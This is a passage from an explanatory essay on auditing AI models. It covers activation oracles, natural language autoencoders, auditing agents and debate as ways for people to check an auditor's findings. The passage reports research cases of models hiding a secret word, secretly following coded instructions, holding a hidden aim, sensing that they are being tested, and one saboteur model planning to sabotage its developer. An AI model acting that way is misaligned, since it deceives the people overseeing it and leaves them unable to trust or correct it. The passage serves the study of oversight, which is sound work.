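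h + |h| × v ÷ |v|,

where |h| and |v| are the lengths of the two patterns. The rest of the prompt asks a question, such as whether the text is positive. Dividing by |v| gives every recorded pattern the same length, so the copy, known as an activation oracle, receives the pattern's proportions but not its overall strength.

The training set had about a million examples with known answers. They included questions about the instructions a model had received, yes/no questions about a text, and questions about the words just before or after the recorded activity. The researchers then tested the oracles on models with secrets that appeared nowhere in the text. Some models gave hints about a secret word but had learned never to say it. The oracle named the word only 21% of the time, though the best earlier method that used internal activity named it just 4% of the time. On models that followed coded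 instructions without revealing them, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the earlier method.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained their own oracles and became cautious about them. Simply rewording a question changed scores by about 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a model's answer on bypassing electronic locks, it gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names. They think their basic training method made such errors worse.

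The order of the options can also affect an oracle's answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in a test or in real use, then asks again with the options reversed and averages the results to offset a bias towards the option listed last.

An oracle can also be right for the wrong reason. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that it may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activity and answer from that. Suppose an auditor asks whether the bank's model treated an applicant as a seasonal worker. The oracle might recover the phrase "once the boats go out again" and answer yes, as any reader would, even if the bank's model had ignored the phrase. Oracles can also make the opposite error. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that can fail to report particular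 concepts even when those concepts are present in the activity.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer a method that needs no question. A natural language autoencoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, with a passage of text in place of the list of features. One model describes the activity x in words, and a second rebuilds it as x̂ from the words alone. Training reduces the average squared difference between x and x̂, and the quality of the result is

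share of variance explained = 1 − (average squared difference ÷ variance of x).

The finished versions reached 0.6 to 0.8. The formula does not reward descriptions for being true or even readable. The researchers kept them readable by first training both models on summaries of texts. Without this step, some early runs produced garbled text that could still be used to rebuild the activity.

The descriptions contain false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which did not fall during training. One description of a passage on Korean history named a historical source the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than others. A person can check all of these claims against the text, but cannot do the same for a claim that the model suspected it was being tested.

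The researchers therefore tested such claims indirectly. They rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more like real requests, and each time the share of answers whose descriptions mentioned a test fell or stayed the same. This is decent evidence that the descriptions follow something in the model, but it doesn't show that they measure how strongly the model suspects a test. Fraser-Taliante and colleagues use the descriptions only for comparisons.

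They also gave both kinds of autoencoder to agents investigating a version of the model with the hidden aim. Natural language autoencoders helped the agents identify the aim without seeing any training data, but sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The 2025 agents had found learned features valuable, but their sparse autoencoder had been trained on the planted documents. The one in this test was trained only on general text and had a feature for adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected the model's odd habits.

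### What the person still has to check

The argument for delegation is that it removes the capacity limit. An agent can compare thousands of transcripts and record every intermediate result. A person then only has to consider a finished claim and its evidence, such as "the model refuses people with irregular incomes", supported by ten pairs of letters, which is little enough for anyone to hold in mind.

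A sceptic would reply that this only moves the limit, because a person now has to judge the auditor, which is another large neural network that nobody fully understands. Rereading everything to see whether the auditor missed something would cancel the time saved. How serious this problem is depends on what people can check without repeating the audit.

Auditors can test the agent on planted faults, but the resulting success rate may not apply to the next model. Averaged over tools, the AuditBench agent found 51.3% of behaviours in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest, and the groups differed only in how the researchers had trained them. Nobody knows which group a real fault would resemble, so auditors can't tell how much a clean result should reassure them. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of a serious fault, and an agent that never flags sound models clears it. The chance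 of a fault falls to about 33% if the agent finds 51.3% of faults, but only to about 44% if it finds 22.2%.

When an agent reports a fault, a person can often confirm it by changing something and seeing what happens. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Descriptions of its activity suggested that the model was representing the user as a Russian speaker before the message mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. They later found the probable cause in the training data, where someone had translated prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. Anyone with access to the data could check those examples without having to trust the tool that led to them.

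In another, less decisive test, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of the model's plan for a rhyme, then adjusted the model's activity to match. The rhyme changed as intended only about half the time.

Spot checks work best on the agent's intermediate results. In the sabotage audit by Treutlein and colleagues, the agent almost always flagged sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, even when its report missed it. Rereading transcripts at random is much less effective. If an agent wrongly clears ten of 2,000 transcripts, someone who rereads 60 at random has about a 26% chance of seeing any of the ten. The human auditor in that sabotage audit also missed evidence, including a case in which a saboteur completed a sentence about its next deployment with a plan to sabotage Anthropic.

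A report can also be accurate but leave out what matters. *How good are slop vestigators* (2026) tested this with the logs of a message board that OpenAI's agents had set up on a German wiki, which human investigators had already analysed. Twelve models had up to two hours to write a report of at most 3,000 words. Another model scored each report, with 70% of the marks for covering the human investigators' findings and 30% for the summary. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score, 51.5%, although it switched to an older model during all three of its two-hour runs. Half-covered findings earned no marks, so this score does not mean that its reports missed half of the findings.

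OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 38.4%. When allowed 5,000 words, its coverage rose by six percentage points, more than any other model's, so part of its problem was choosing what to include. The exercise was also easier than METR's investigation in one respect, because the models received a fixed set of logs and didn't have to notice that any were missing.

A second auditor can catch what the first one missed if it looks in different places. With Petri's transcripts, the AuditBench agent identified models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. But it identified models with a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs with the transcripts, compared with 60 for chat alone. An auditor who used both methods would have done better than with either one alone. Another company's auditors may also help, and in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's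 public models.

A second auditor adds much less if it shares the first one's blind spots. Suppose each misses 30% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, only 9% of faults get past both. If 20% of faults are invisible to both and each misses another 10% independently, about 21% get past both. The wiki exercise gives a reason to worry that models from the same company share blind spots. OpenAI's models were much less likely than the others to attribute the agents to an AI company, even when the researchers edited the logs to name Anthropic. The researchers found no significant sign of loyalty to a particular company, but three OpenAI models that agreed with one another would still have left out the same finding.

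### A proof that nobody can survey

Mathematicians have faced a similar problem. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. The proof depended on thousands of computer calculations that people could not check by hand, and some mathematicians did not accept it at first. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that a proof should be surveyable, meaning that mathematicians can read through and verify it.

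Georges Gonthier later led a project to write the proof in a form that a program called Rocq (then Coq) could check. Rocq's core checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules and rejects any that does not follow. The core is small compared with the proofs it can check, and the same for every theorem, so experts can examine it closely. It does not matter whether a mathematician or an unreliable program proposed the steps. People do not have to survey the proof, but they do have to trust the core and the computer it runs on, and confirm that the formal statement really is about colouring maps.

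The bank's auditor can make a comparable check on one kind of result. If the agent reports that changing an applicant's address changes the model's decision, anyone can verify this by running both versions of the letter through the model, even if nobody understands how the agent found them.

A report that the model has no serious fault is harder to check. To use a checker like Rocq's, someone would first have to state exactly what counts as a fault in terms of the model's inputs and outputs. Gross and colleagues did this for "picks the largest of four numbers", but nobody knows how to do it for "has no hidden aim" or "treats applicants fairly". Even when a property can be stated exactly, the known proofs become too weak to be useful in large models. An agent instead provides a set of conversations in which it found no fault, which doesn't rule out a fault in the next one.

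Most audits therefore rely on another language model as the checker. To grade the agents in the hidden-aim exercise, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues marked 22 reports by hand and revised the grader's instructions until it agreed with them. This is sensible, but it only shows that the grader matches two people's judgement on those 22 reports. A language model may fail on an unfamiliar report without any sign of the error, whereas the proof checker Rocq applies the same rules to new proofs as to old ones.

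### Can AI help people judge better?

If no program can check the auditor, another AI system might help a person do it. It could criticise the auditor's report, or two systems could debate whether the report is right, with the person as judge. Early results were promising. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes an experiment in which people checking summaries found about 50% more flaws when they could also read criticisms written by a model.

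Later results are mixed. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers on subjects where they were unlikely to know anything the AI system didn't. Several simple forms of assistance did not improve their accuracy overall. The studies covered only simple methods and questions with two possible answers, but the same problem may arise whenever the AI system is already accurate. Suppose it answers 90 of 100 such questions correctly. A person who overrules half of its ten mistakes gains five right answers. If she also overrules one in 15 of its correct answers, she loses six, and would have scored higher by accepting every answer.

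Debate has done better in some experiments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after two AI systems had argued opposite sides, and they were right 70.1% of the time. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, so people may not have been the best judges available.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helped human judges correct themselves but did not help weaker AI judges, which is a reason to keep people involved. Hearing a single expert argue for one answer did not help. Accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%, a difference well within chance. An auditor may likewise gain little from one persuasive report, and a second system assigned to attack the report may be more useful than a longer explanation from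 the first.

These experiments use questions with known answers, so the researchers can tell when a judge is wrong, which an auditor usually can't do. The advantage may also shrink as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability, but all four methods succeeded less often as the gap widened.
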